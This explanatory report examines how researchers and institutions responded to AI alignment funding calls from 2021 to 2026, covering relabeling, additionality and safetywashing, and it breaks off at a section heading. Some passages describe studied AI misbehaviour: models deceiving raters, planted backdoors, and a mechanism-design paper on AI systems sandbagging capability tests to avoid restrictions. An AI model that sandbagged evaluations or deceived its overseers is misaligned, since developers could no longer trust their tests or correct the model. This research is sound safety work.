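# How researchers and institutions responded to large alignment funding calls

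## What an alignment funding call is, and the main calls since 2021

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers problems such as keeping criminals from using AI to break into computer networks. A call, or request for proposals (RFP), is a published invitation to apply for research money on stated topics. Since 2021, and especially since late 2023, philanthropies, governments and AI companies have published a series of large calls for alignment research, including two in 2025 worth roughly $40 million and £27 million.

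When developers train a chatbot, people rate its answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder, described several ways this could go wrong with more capable systems in its 2021 call. The task may be too complex for the raters to judge. The model may learn to produce work that looks good to them but isn't. Or it may behave well throughout training and then pursue a different goal in a situation that training never covered. When OpenAI announced its *Superalignment Fast Grants* in December 2023, it gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety.

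Some alignment researchers try to understand a model's internal workings (interpretability). Others use AI systems to help people check the output of other AI systems (scalable oversight), or deliberately plant a hidden fault in a model to test whether standard safety training removes it.

### From published text to money spent

The Alignment Project, a call from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), followed a fairly typical path. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives dates for most of the steps. Applications opened on 30 July 2025, and expressions of interest (EOIs) were due by 10 September. An EOI is a short first-stage application used to decide who may submit a full proposal. This one allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget, and teams could list their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. AISI promised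 an answer within a week.

Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to work with a "research sponsor", an AISI expert who helped turn the EOI into a full proposal and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the proposals, and the other funders behind the call could score them by their own criteria. Winners had two weeks to sign a funding agreement and were to start about two weeks after that. AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestones, so the host institution has to cover expenses first and recover the money later. Each project ends with a final report.

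Decisions were scheduled for November 2025, and the awards were publicly announced in February 2026. By then, more than 800 applications had led to 101 full proposals and 60 awards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on initial applications or full proposals.

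Other funders ask for much less or much more at the first step. For Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the EOI was 300 words. Open Philanthropy was due to reply within two weeks and to decide roughly two months after the full proposal. It described the call as "partly an experiment" to gauge demand, and encouraged people to send an EOI even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. The US National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) had no EOI stage. Applicants started with a project description of up to 15 pages with four compulsory sections, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of them.

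### The main calls

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call sought projects on deep learning systems, meaning software that learns from data through many-layered neural networks. It offered four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. Open Philanthropy put the total awarded at $15.7 million in March 2024. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put it at $16.6 million by May 2025 and names 24 recipients, all but one of whom worked at academic institutions. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's founding partner, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, but its 2021 and 2025 calls carry the older name.

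The NSF program covered much more than alignment. In autumn 2023, NSF announced its first awards, totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects. Many were about robots, self-driving cars or power systems, though a Harvard project dealt with generative AI. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and several philanthropies set up in late 2023, is also broad. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants totaling over $5 million, from calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. The Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

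The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with Systemic Safety grants, which went to 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI failures, and added a Challenge Fund in March 2025. AISI's *Grants* page describes both. The much larger Alignment Project came next. It opened with over £15 million, and the offer included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). New backers then raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also promised a second round for summer 2026. That plan seems to have lapsed, because AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now calls a similar program in 2026 unlikely, though AISI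 expects to run other academic grants. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for projects in general, and 4 to 6 months for those AISI funds directly.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced its first 27 grants in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Another call that year, under its *AI Safety Science*, covered models that use extra computation while answering. Its main 2026 call, on "trustworthy AI", had a deadline of 17 May. In August, a smaller joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offered awards of up to $1 million over one or two years for work on the safety of interacting AI systems.

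| Date | Funder and call | Sum | Award size | Length | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy, deep learning systems | $16.6M awarded | Up to $1M | Up to 2 years | Anyone |
| Feb 2023 | NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20M planned | Up to $800,000, or up to $1.5M | Up to 3 years, or up to 4 | US universities and research nonprofits |
| Late 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $10M | About $450,000 on average in the 11-grant cohort | — | Grantees include universities, nonprofits and companies |
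| Dec 2023 | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10M | $100,000–$2M; $150,000 for graduate students | 1 year for students | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals |
| 2024 | AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety grants | 20 projects | — | — | — |
| Mar 2025 | AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | — | £50,000–£200,000 | — | Universities and nonprofits, UK and abroad |
| Feb 2025 | Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety, 21 research areas | About $40M planned | $50,000–$5M | Typically 6 months to 2 years | Anyone, including graduate students |
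| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | $10M for the first 27 projects | Up to $500,000 in the later 2025 call | 12–18 months in that call | — |
| July 2025 | AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £15M, later £27M | £50,000–£1M | 6–24 months | Staff of universities, nonprofits and companies in any country |
| 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | — | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M and above | 1–3 years | Individuals, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits worldwide |

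Adding up the third column would give a misleading total, because some entries are planned amounts and others are money awarded, and because the funders pay into each other's programs. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the NSF program, and both OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences put money into the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project.

The eligibility column also omits some conditions. Open Philanthropy in 2025 and Schmidt Sciences in 2026 capped indirect costs, the overheads a university charges for buildings and administration, at 10 percent. AISI let PhD students join a team, but they could lead one only if the university employed them.

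### One laboratory, three responses

Whether a call produces new alignment research depends on what the winners would have done without it. Suppose a university laboratory has six researchers. Two already plan to spend the next two years studying why language models state wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Two others write software that reads medical scans. A call lists honesty in AI systems among its topics, and the laboratory wins a grant that pays two researchers for two years, or four researcher-years.

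The professor could put the overconfidence project into the proposal and describe it as research on honest AI. This is relabeling, which means describing current or planned work in the words of a call without changing the work. The laboratory still gains, because the grant pays two salaries that another budget would have covered. The freed money might well go into medical scans.

Or the two people on medical scans could drop their project and start testing whether language models hide their abilities from evaluators. That would be redirection, which means moving existing researchers from one subject to another, so that the new work replaces other work. If each of them needs six months to learn the new subject, medical imaging loses four researcher-years and alignment gains three useful ones. The year spent learning is part of the switching cost, which is the time, lost output and risk a researcher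 bears in moving to a new subject.

The laboratory could also hire two physicists who would otherwise have gone into finance. This would add four researcher-years of alignment work without shrinking any other project, or somewhat fewer because the physicists would also have to learn the field.

Additionality is the part of the funded research that would not have happened without the call. The relabeled project has none. The redirected project and the physicists' project are both fully additional alignment research. Redirection takes research away from another science, but a funder who cares only about alignment may not mind. Additionality also depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. If the two physicists had offers from another alignment group, hiring them here adds little.

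On a funder's list of awards all three cases look the same: one laboratory, one grant, one project on honest AI.

Funders know about the problem, and several have written rules against it. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", an additionality test that relies on the applicant's own word. NSF ruled out proposals in which safety would improve mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. For its larger 2026 grants, Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are demonstrably a main focus of the lead researcher, which should discourage professors from adding safety as a side project in a busy laboratory.

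Other terms favor applicants with a track record. The Alignment Project required both novelty and a record of relevant work, and AISI told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered in the field. Reviewers applying that test will tend to prefer applicants whose proposals are close to their existing work, and those proposals are also the easiest to relabel. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI required no alignment experience and said it was looking for people new to the field. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to its two earlier programs to bring their projects to the Alignment Project. Those projects predate the call but aren't necessarily relabeled, since an earlier AISI call may have prompted them. Such cases make it hard to tie a given piece of research to a given call.

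### Three views, and where they part

One view is that calls bring new people and ideas into alignment. Its supporters expect many cases like that of the physicists, and expect researchers who switch to alignment to stay after the grant ends. Sceptics think calls mostly lead researchers to relabel work already under way, so the funder's portfolio grows faster than the research does. A third view is that alignment research is now limited by the number of people who can lead projects, rather than by money. If so, a larger call mostly makes funders compete for the same few hundred people, and a funder might do better with active grantmaking, which means identifying a gap and recruiting someone to fill it instead of waiting for applications.

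These views can all be partly true of the same call. Newcomers could submit most of the EOIs while established laboratories with renamed projects take most of the awards. But the views differ on matters of fact. If funders turned away many proposals they thought good, money was still short, which counts against the third view, at least for that call. If the winners' topics are close to those of their previous papers, that supports the sceptics, though less than it first appears, because good researchers usually move to neighboring subjects. It also matters whether the newcomers stayed, whether universities created posts for them, and whether a grant of one or two years gives a professor time to hire anyone. Surges of funding in other sciences offer some guide to what usually happens. The hardest question is what the winners would have done without the grant, and the best available comparison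 is probably with applicants who narrowly missed an award.

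## The view that calls bring new people and ideas into alignment

Like OpenAI, other funders wrote their calls with outsiders in mind. In 2025 Open Philanthropy encouraged researchers to apply even if they had "barely thought about" its topics, because it had seen many people switch into safety research over the previous few years and do useful work. The AI Security Institute wrote that solving alignment would take experts from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

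UK AISI's alignment team has also given the fullest account of why outsiders should be able to help, in a research agenda from May 2025. The team takes a proposed method for making AI systems safe and writes out, step by step, the argument a developer would have to make for it. Some steps have no good support yet. The team tries to restate each gap as a problem in an established field, then looks for people in that field who aren't working on alignment and pays them to work on the problem.

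One such method is debate, in which developers train AI systems to argue with each other under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. A known weakness is that a dishonest debater can quickly build a tangled argument that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute. Whether better rules could fix this is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and a complexity theorist can work on it without knowing much about the rest of alignment. The team thought the problems already identified could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field then had.

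Some funders also want newcomers because they are likely to think differently from people already in the field. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its contribution to the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It argued that AI companies have no particular advantage in some kinds of research, and that today's dominant methods may not scale as expected. In that case, it would help to have outside groups whose work is "uncorrelated" with the companies' own.

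### What a call changes for a researcher

A professor of economic theory might have read about AI risk but never published on it. She has half-finished papers, students who chose her for her subject, and colleagues who know how to judge her work. She may well think alignment is important but has never had a good moment to start working on it.

Researchers new to alignment can struggle to find a problem they are equipped to solve, and a good call can save them months of reading. Open Philanthropy's guide to its 21 research areas gave key papers and example projects for each. UK AISI sorted its questions by discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own. Its page for economists, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, includes a question that a contract theorist could start on right away. It builds on a result that the economist Gabriel Carroll published in 2015, which showed that an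 employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do may do best to pay a fixed share of output. Carroll's proof assumes that the worker can't do anything really destructive, such as sabotaging the firm. AISI asks what the best arrangement would be if an AI agent might have that option, given that tighter restrictions also make the agent less useful.

A tenured professor already has a salary, so a grant mostly pays for other people's time. OpenAI split its $150,000 student fellowship equally between a stipend and research costs, including computing, so a doctoral student could work on alignment even if the supervisor had no money for it. Open Philanthropy offered start-up packages for new university laboratories, and people still looking for a faculty job could apply. New professors have to decide what their laboratories will work on, so this is a sensible time to reach them. For experimental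 work, AISI offered cloud computing that few university groups could afford.

The short expression of interest (EOI) reduces the work of applying. Suppose an EOI takes two days to write and a full proposal takes twenty. AISI invited about one applicant in eight to the second stage, so an average applicant could expect to spend four and a half days in all, compared with twenty if the call required a full proposal at the start. A professor who is merely curious about alignment might risk four or five days on an application, but probably not twenty.

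A newcomer's first idea will often miss the point, and funders can help with that too. Open Philanthropy answered some EOIs with "revise and resubmit", and kept its form open for three months after the deadline so that those applicants could try again. At AISI, the research sponsor helped shortlisted applicants explain how their results would make AI systems safer. Winners can also discuss ideas with an AISI expert throughout the project. Someone new to a field normally gets that kind of help from colleagues, but an economist interested in alignment may not have any colleagues who work on it.

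A grant might also help a researcher justify alignment work to a department head, but the evidence for this is thin. Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering announced its professors' Alignment Project awards in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and mentioned how many proposals they had beaten. Departments announce all sorts of grants this way, which suggests that Stanford saw this one as normal, but doesn't show that alignment papers help anyone get tenure.

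### What the grantmakers report

Jake Mendel funds technical AI safety research at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), he wrote that he spends most of his time bringing in better proposals by writing funding calls, pitching research topics to promising people and steering applicants towards bolder plans. He believes some of the people he sees giving talks at conferences wouldn't be there without his grants.

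Max Nadeau, another grantmaker on the team, made a stronger claim in a comment under Mendel's post. He wrote that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, "many of whom wouldn't have worked on AI ...". Nadeau also thought that the 2025 call's sections on interpretability and theory had drawn better proposals because Mendel, who knows those areas well, had helped to write them. If so, the wording of a call matters as well as the money behind it. Another commenter used the call to prompt people to think about which experiments they would like to run, or learn to run. Some of those people may have entered the field without applying, so they would not appear on any funder's list.

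Mendel's main example is Theorem, a company that works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Jason Gross initially asked for $10,000 for computing to run an experiment. Mendel talked with him and his colleague Rajashree Agrawal several times, urged them to plan something bigger, and eventually gave them $1 million to found the company. According to Mendel, both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

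Theorem has since raised another $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, when it had four employees, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. Its founders train AI models to write the proofs, which used to take specialists years. One customer put 16,000 lines of Theorem's AI-generated code into use without reading them, relying on a specification a few hundred lines long and an automated check that the code matched it. This is close to OpenAI's example of the million lines of code, so Theorem's work is relevant to alignment, even though the company also sells to chip designers.

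The case is better evidence that a grantmaker's advice has an effect than that published calls do. Mendel dates the $10,000 request to about a year before his late-2025 post, so it may well have come before the call opened in February, and he doesn't mention a call when he describes it. Gross had already done his doctorate on verified cryptography, so his subject stayed much the same, though the grant seems to have changed the scale of what he attempted and perhaps the purpose.

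### The grant to Bergemann and Morris

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are a clearer test, because they won their funding through a call. Both are economists who work on mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules so that people with private information and their own interests still produce the outcome the designer wants. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay, and tries to find rules that give bidders a reason to reveal it. Bergemann and Morris had spent about twenty years on cases where the designer knows very little about the participants, and their book on the subject, *Robust Mechanism Design*, came out in 2012.

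UK AISI cited two works by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris in its questions for economists. It cited their 2005 paper on robust mechanism design when it asked whether safety measures would hold up if an AI system had abilities that no one had anticipated, and their 2019 survey of information design when it asked what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal.

When the AI Security Institute announced the grant, it said the project would build a framework for balancing capability against safety. One line of work would model how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time. The other was "memory design". Developers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets, which no employer can do with staff, and this might give them new ways to shape its behavior.

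A first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), followed about seven months after the announcement and acknowledges AISI's grant. Andrew Koh lists affiliations with Columbia University and Google DeepMind. The paper is about a designer who knows neither what an AI system wants nor what it can do. The authors assume that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks.

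They apply this to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The best action is a number θ that the designer can't see. If the AI system takes action a, the designer loses (a − θ)². The system prefers the action θ + b, where b is its bias, so it loses (a − θ − b)². The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable systems have less bias, the designer will want to give them more freedom. A capable system then has no reason to pretend to be weak, since that would only bring tighter limits, and the designer does as well as if she had known its abilities and bias from the start. If more capable systems have more bias, the designer will want to restrict them more tightly, but they can avoid that by failing the test on purpose. The test is then useless, and the best she can do is set the same limits for every system.

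AI companies do use tests of this kind when deciding how far to deploy a model, so the second case is a real worry. The paper doesn't settle which case applies. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylized and hope that empirical work will follow. They also assume that the system has stable preferences and that the designer sets the rules once, without revising them in response to what the system does. *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, took up that last assumption. It reported that the paper had spread widely on social media, and proposed borrowing from electricity markets in which prices adjust every few minutes to correct for excess demand. This is only one blog post, but its author, an economist with a background in power grids, was now writing about AI alignment because other economists had.

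Koh's record complicates what so far looks like the result supporters of calls hope for. Koh's CV (2025) shows that he was Morris's doctoral student, had held fellowships at the Forethought Foundation and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had written a handbook chapter on AI agents with Gillian Hadfield. In October 2025, a month after the EOI deadline and about four months before AISI announced its awards, Koh's *Research Statement* described a paper with Sivakorn Sanguanmoo that "pave[s] the way for memory design in games" and discussed what it meant for artificial agents. Some of the memory work was therefore under way before any grant money arrived. Other theorists were getting interested too. In September 2025, Annie Liang and Drew Fudenberg, who was also on Koh's dissertation committee, posted a paper about delegating to an AI system whose alignment is unknown.

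AISI's grant supported a different paper from the one on memory. Its main subject is how to deal with an agent whose abilities are unknown, which was one of the questions on AISI's list. Memory and behavior over time come up mainly as directions for future work. The call may have steered the work toward that question, but so could Koh's post at Google DeepMind. A reasonable guess is that Koh would have written about AI agents without the call, and that Bergemann and Morris would have done less of this work or started later.

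### Doubts about this view, and the replies

Mendel and Nadeau chose the grants whose effects they describe, and Mendel was advertising jobs on his own team when he wrote. Neither lists the researchers who switched or compares them with applicants the team turned down. Grantmakers also learn about an applicant's other options largely from the applicant, who has a strong incentive to say that the grant will change what they do.

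Funders have some basis for this view, since they talk to applicants at length and know the fields they fund well enough to notice when someone has never worked on safety before. Anyone working only from a list of awards knows much less. Gross and Agrawal also credited the grant after they had found other investors, which is some evidence that it mattered, though founders tend to be generous in crediting early backers.

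The difficulty of changing fields is a more serious problem for this view, because a grant lasting a year or two may not make up for it. AISI's answer is to translate the problem so that researchers can stay in their own field. Bergemann and Morris kept doing mechanism design, with an AI system in place of the bidder, and didn't have to learn how to train a neural network. This must make switching much easier, but it also makes a real switch hard to tell from relabeling, since the grant winner's methods, vocabulary and co-authors all stay the same.

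New people won't necessarily work on the right things, either. Another commenter under Mendel's post, who had criticized Coefficient Giving before, thought that most of its grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, and so mostly didn't fund work that people with that understanding would find useful. Any such gap in the understanding of the people who write a call will also affect newcomers who rely on it to choose a problem.

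A winner who already had alignment funding can be evidence for either side. AISI showcased a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. Ganguli had already received alignment money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, according to Good Ventures, so AISI can't claim to have brought him into the field. But if the earlier grant did, it had the lasting effect that supporters of calls hope for, since he was still proposing alignment research about four years later.

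On this view, a call can be worthwhile even if most of its grants fail, provided the newcomers stay. Suppose a quarter of AISI's 60 projects each brought in one person who would otherwise have worked on something else. If those 15 people stayed in alignment for ten years, the £27 million would have added 150 researcher-years at £180,000 each, even if the other 45 projects added nothing. If they left after two years, when the grants ran out, each added year would have cost £900,000.

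## The view that calls mostly rename work already under way

That calculation assumes the call changed what 15 people work on. Sceptics suspect the real number is much smaller, because scientists usually decide what to study and then look for funding. A physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons says that what a grant is "for" has little influence on how scientists spend it, except for big experiments and grants with very specific purposes. Some scientists win money for applied work and fit more abstract projects into their downtime. Others use a grant to support a promising student whom a colleague can't afford.

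### Why it makes sense to relabel

Researchers can present existing work as alignment research without lying. A professor might study robustness, meaning how well an AI system copes with inputs unlike those in its training data. She can truthfully tell a car maker that her work will stop self-driving cars from misreading dirty road signs, and tell an alignment funder that it will show how AI systems behave in situations that training never covered, which is one of the dangers Open Philanthropy described in 2021.

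Engineers can also use interpretability tools to find out why a network makes a mistake and fix it, and people worried about hidden goals can use the same tools to look for them. Uncertainty estimation studies whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It interests hospitals that want to know when to ignore an automated diagnosis, as well as people who want AI systems to be honest about what they don't know.

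If the professor renames her project, she keeps her software, her data and the students halfway through their doctorates. She probably also has a better chance of winning funding, since working code and several papers make it easy to show feasibility and team capability, two of the criteria the AI Security Institute applied to the Alignment Project. Innovation was also a criterion, which should help newcomers, but an established professor can usually present the next step in her own program as new. Reviewers can reasonably prefer her, since past results are often the best evidence they have that a team will deliver.

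Funders and universities both encourage researchers to match their expertise to a call. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy advised newcomers to use its list of topics to find promising directions for their expertise. At Ohio State University, a staff member presented four open Schmidt Sciences calls to professors in March 2026, on subjects from trustworthy AI to modeling materials. She also showed them a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from TDAI, the university's data analytics institute. A professor who searches such a database already has a research program and is looking for a funder whose wording fits it.

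### How scientists adapt to funders

In *The art of getting funded*, Grit Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made researchers more dependent on outside money. She found that the physicists chose funders strategically and adapted their research to suit those funders. Their strategies depended on national funding conditions, and top scientists behaved differently from the rest. Adapting affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was, not just the wording.

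Laudel thought her findings would apply to other fields that need expensive resources and have moved from regular budgets to outside grants. Experimental machine learning probably qualifies because of its computing bills. Economic theorists need little besides time, so they should feel less pressure to make their work look like what a funder wants.

*Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, a later chapter by Laudel (2023), sorts what researchers do into four kinds: trying to change the funding environment, finding new ways to get money, finding new ways to use it, and changing the content of their research. Relabeling is a way to get money, while a funder who publishes a call hopes that researchers will change the content of their work. The same researcher may do some of both.

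*Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel's review of the wider literature, confirms that "window dressing" is an important part of how researchers seek grants. It also describes "bootlegging", which complicates the sceptics' case. Selection panels favor proposals linked to an applicant's earlier work, so researchers who want to start something new often pay for the first steps out of a grant for something else.

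Suppose a computer scientist hopes for alignment funding and knows she won't be taken seriously without early results. She uses money meant for robotics to run her first alignment experiments. When a call opens a year later, her work is already under way. An outsider comparing her proposal with her recent papers would probably conclude that she had relabeled existing work, even though she might never have started it without the prospect of a call.

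Relabeling also seems to depend on how secure a laboratory's other funding is. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 comparison by Leydesdorff and Gauthier of how Canadian and Dutch scientists responded to national priority programs. The Canadians seem to have treated the programs as an alternative source of money for their existing research, while the Dutch, who had more slack in their basic funding, used them to expand research on the chosen priorities. If alignment is similar, the laboratories that most need a grant may be the most likely to relabel their work.

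Danish biomedical researchers also felt considerable pressure to adapt their work as competition rose and money went to fewer specialties, according to *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*. But most of this research relies on interviews with scientists, who may not know, or may not want to admit, how much a funder influenced them. Gläser and Laudel, who have spent years studying the behavior that sceptics complain about, note that researchers have rarely connected such accounts to changes in a whole field. Even so, they take a more moderate position than the sceptics and see little doubt that targeted funding increases both research on the intended topics and window dressing.

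### What happened when nanotechnology became a priority

In early 2000, President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, and other countries hurried to match it. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe what happened next, drawing on earlier studies and their own experience of the field. Scientists began to mention nanotechnology more emphatically in their proposals, and research centers put the word in their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

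Much of the science called nanotechnology was older than the label. Joachim Schummer and Davis Baird, who edited two journals in the philosophy of science and technology, recalled that fifteen years earlier people would have classed the same ideas as synthetic chemistry or materials science. The 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics honored the scanning tunneling microscope, and people now list it as a milestone of nanotechnology. But Rip and Voß found that neither the press release nor the winners' speech mentioned nanotechnology. The winners described their work as surface science.

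Rip and Voß call nanotechnology an "umbrella term", a broad label that links many kinds of research to a public goal and so helps scientists raise money. "Alignment" works in much the same way when one funding call covers economists, physicists and people who study language models. But a new label doesn't show whether scientists changed their experiments, and Rip and Voß didn't try to count how many did.

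Stine Grodal studied the arguments over what belonged to nanotechnology. The field's core communities tried to narrow the definition to keep out groups at the edge that wanted a share of the resources. Those groups identified only weakly with nanotechnology and followed their own interests, whether or not their work fit the definition.

### Safetywashing

AI safety has had a similar argument about its boundaries. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers and companies could present ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They examined benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and asked whether those labeled as safety tests measured anything besides general ability.

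They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of results that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100 percent if two rankings match and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average.

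| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
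| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score always means a safer model here, so the negative figures mean more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A company could improve its scores on those just by training a bigger model.

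Their results on uncertainty show how easily this can happen by accident. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model gets a share p of its answers right when it states confidence c, the score is the average of (p − c)² plus the average of p(1 − p). Only the first average measures honesty about uncertainty.

Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer, while another is right 90 percent of the time and assigns 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better, because the second is right more often. In the study's language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration alone. A professor who made a model more accurate could therefore sincerely report the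 better Brier score as progress on AI honesty.

Ren and colleagues suggested that researchers may present work as safety to appeal to grantmakers, even when it mainly advances capabilities. They had no data on grants, so the study shows that such safetywashing would be easy, but not how common it is. Safetywashing also differs from relabeling. A laboratory that renames an existing study of deceptive models is relabeling good safety research, while a completely new project started for a call could produce only a more capable model.

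The complaint that a call renames existing work is easy to confuse with an objection to its topic. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous defun (2024) questioned grants from an Open Philanthropy call for tests of how well AI agents do real-world tasks. At least two had gone to professors who also build agents, and one gave Princeton $1,045,620. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but developers can also use them as targets. Open Philanthropy had asked for this kind of test, so defun's complaint is about its choice of topic.

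There are good objections to the Safetywashing study. GPQA's creators meant it to supply hard questions for oversight experiments, which test whether people can get the truth from a system that knows more than they do. The system's score when working alone is a poor measure of whether people can do this. Ren and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that existing tests don't separate the safety benefit from general ability. That is fair, but a weakness in the tests doesn't make the research ordinary capability work. Their evidence on "alignment" also came from tests of which answers people like, while most alignment funders worry about systems that give likable answers and are still unsafe.

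Another difficulty is that safety work may make models more capable, as AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues. If so, some of the correlation comes from successful alignment research. Ren and colleagues also found that MT-Bench scores rose with the computing power used in training, which fits their own explanation better. But companies that spend the most on computing may also do the most alignment training, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

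The study also reflects the state of models in 2024, when the strongest it tested included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues thought that some older robustness tests had once measured something separate from capability but had stopped doing so as models changed. They left out interpretability and the detection of hidden faults, which lacked established benchmarks, so their figures omit much of the work that alignment calls fund.

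### Silverstein and Ganguli's optimizer

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's Alignment Project grant is a good test of the sceptics' view because their main tool, an optimizer, is clearly older than the call. Optimizers adjust a neural network during training to reduce its errors. On a landscape where lower ground means less error, ordinary optimizers move downhill and settle in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one.

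Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), based on the physics of a particle that moves without friction. Since the particle loses no energy, it doesn't stop in the first valley it reaches. It moves chaotically, like a ball on an oddly shaped billiard table. Nobody can predict its path for long, but physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape.

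In January 2025, six months before applications opened, *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (Silverstein and Zheng, 2025) used ECD to make training more stable for neural networks that analyze particle physics data. In a conference abstract, Silverstein reported good small-scale results in machine learning and in solving equations, described a use in string theory, and listed larger machine-learning experiments as already in progress. The AISI project will also test ECD at larger scale and check whether a change to the network's design speeds up training and improves performance. Any AI company would be interested in the results, whether or not it cared about alignment.

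But AISI also expects the pair to test whether ECD can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones, an experiment that particle physicists have no obvious reason to run. Learning to please the raters, for example, may be simpler than learning to do what they want. If developers could calculate the odds of each outcome, they might be able to change those odds.

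The sceptics will have more support if the project's papers are mostly about faster training. A test on a network that could learn either a known good solution or a known bad one would weaken their case, unless Silverstein or Ganguli had planned it before the call. For now, it seems most likely that AISI is paying partly for larger tests that Silverstein wanted to run anyway and partly for an alignment question she might not otherwise have asked.

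A grant to Princeton supported a more obvious change of subject. Open Philanthropy gave the university $500,000 over four years, partly so that two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students could explore moving to alignment from optimization algorithms, much the same subject as Silverstein's optimizer.

### Huan Sun's two grants at Ohio State

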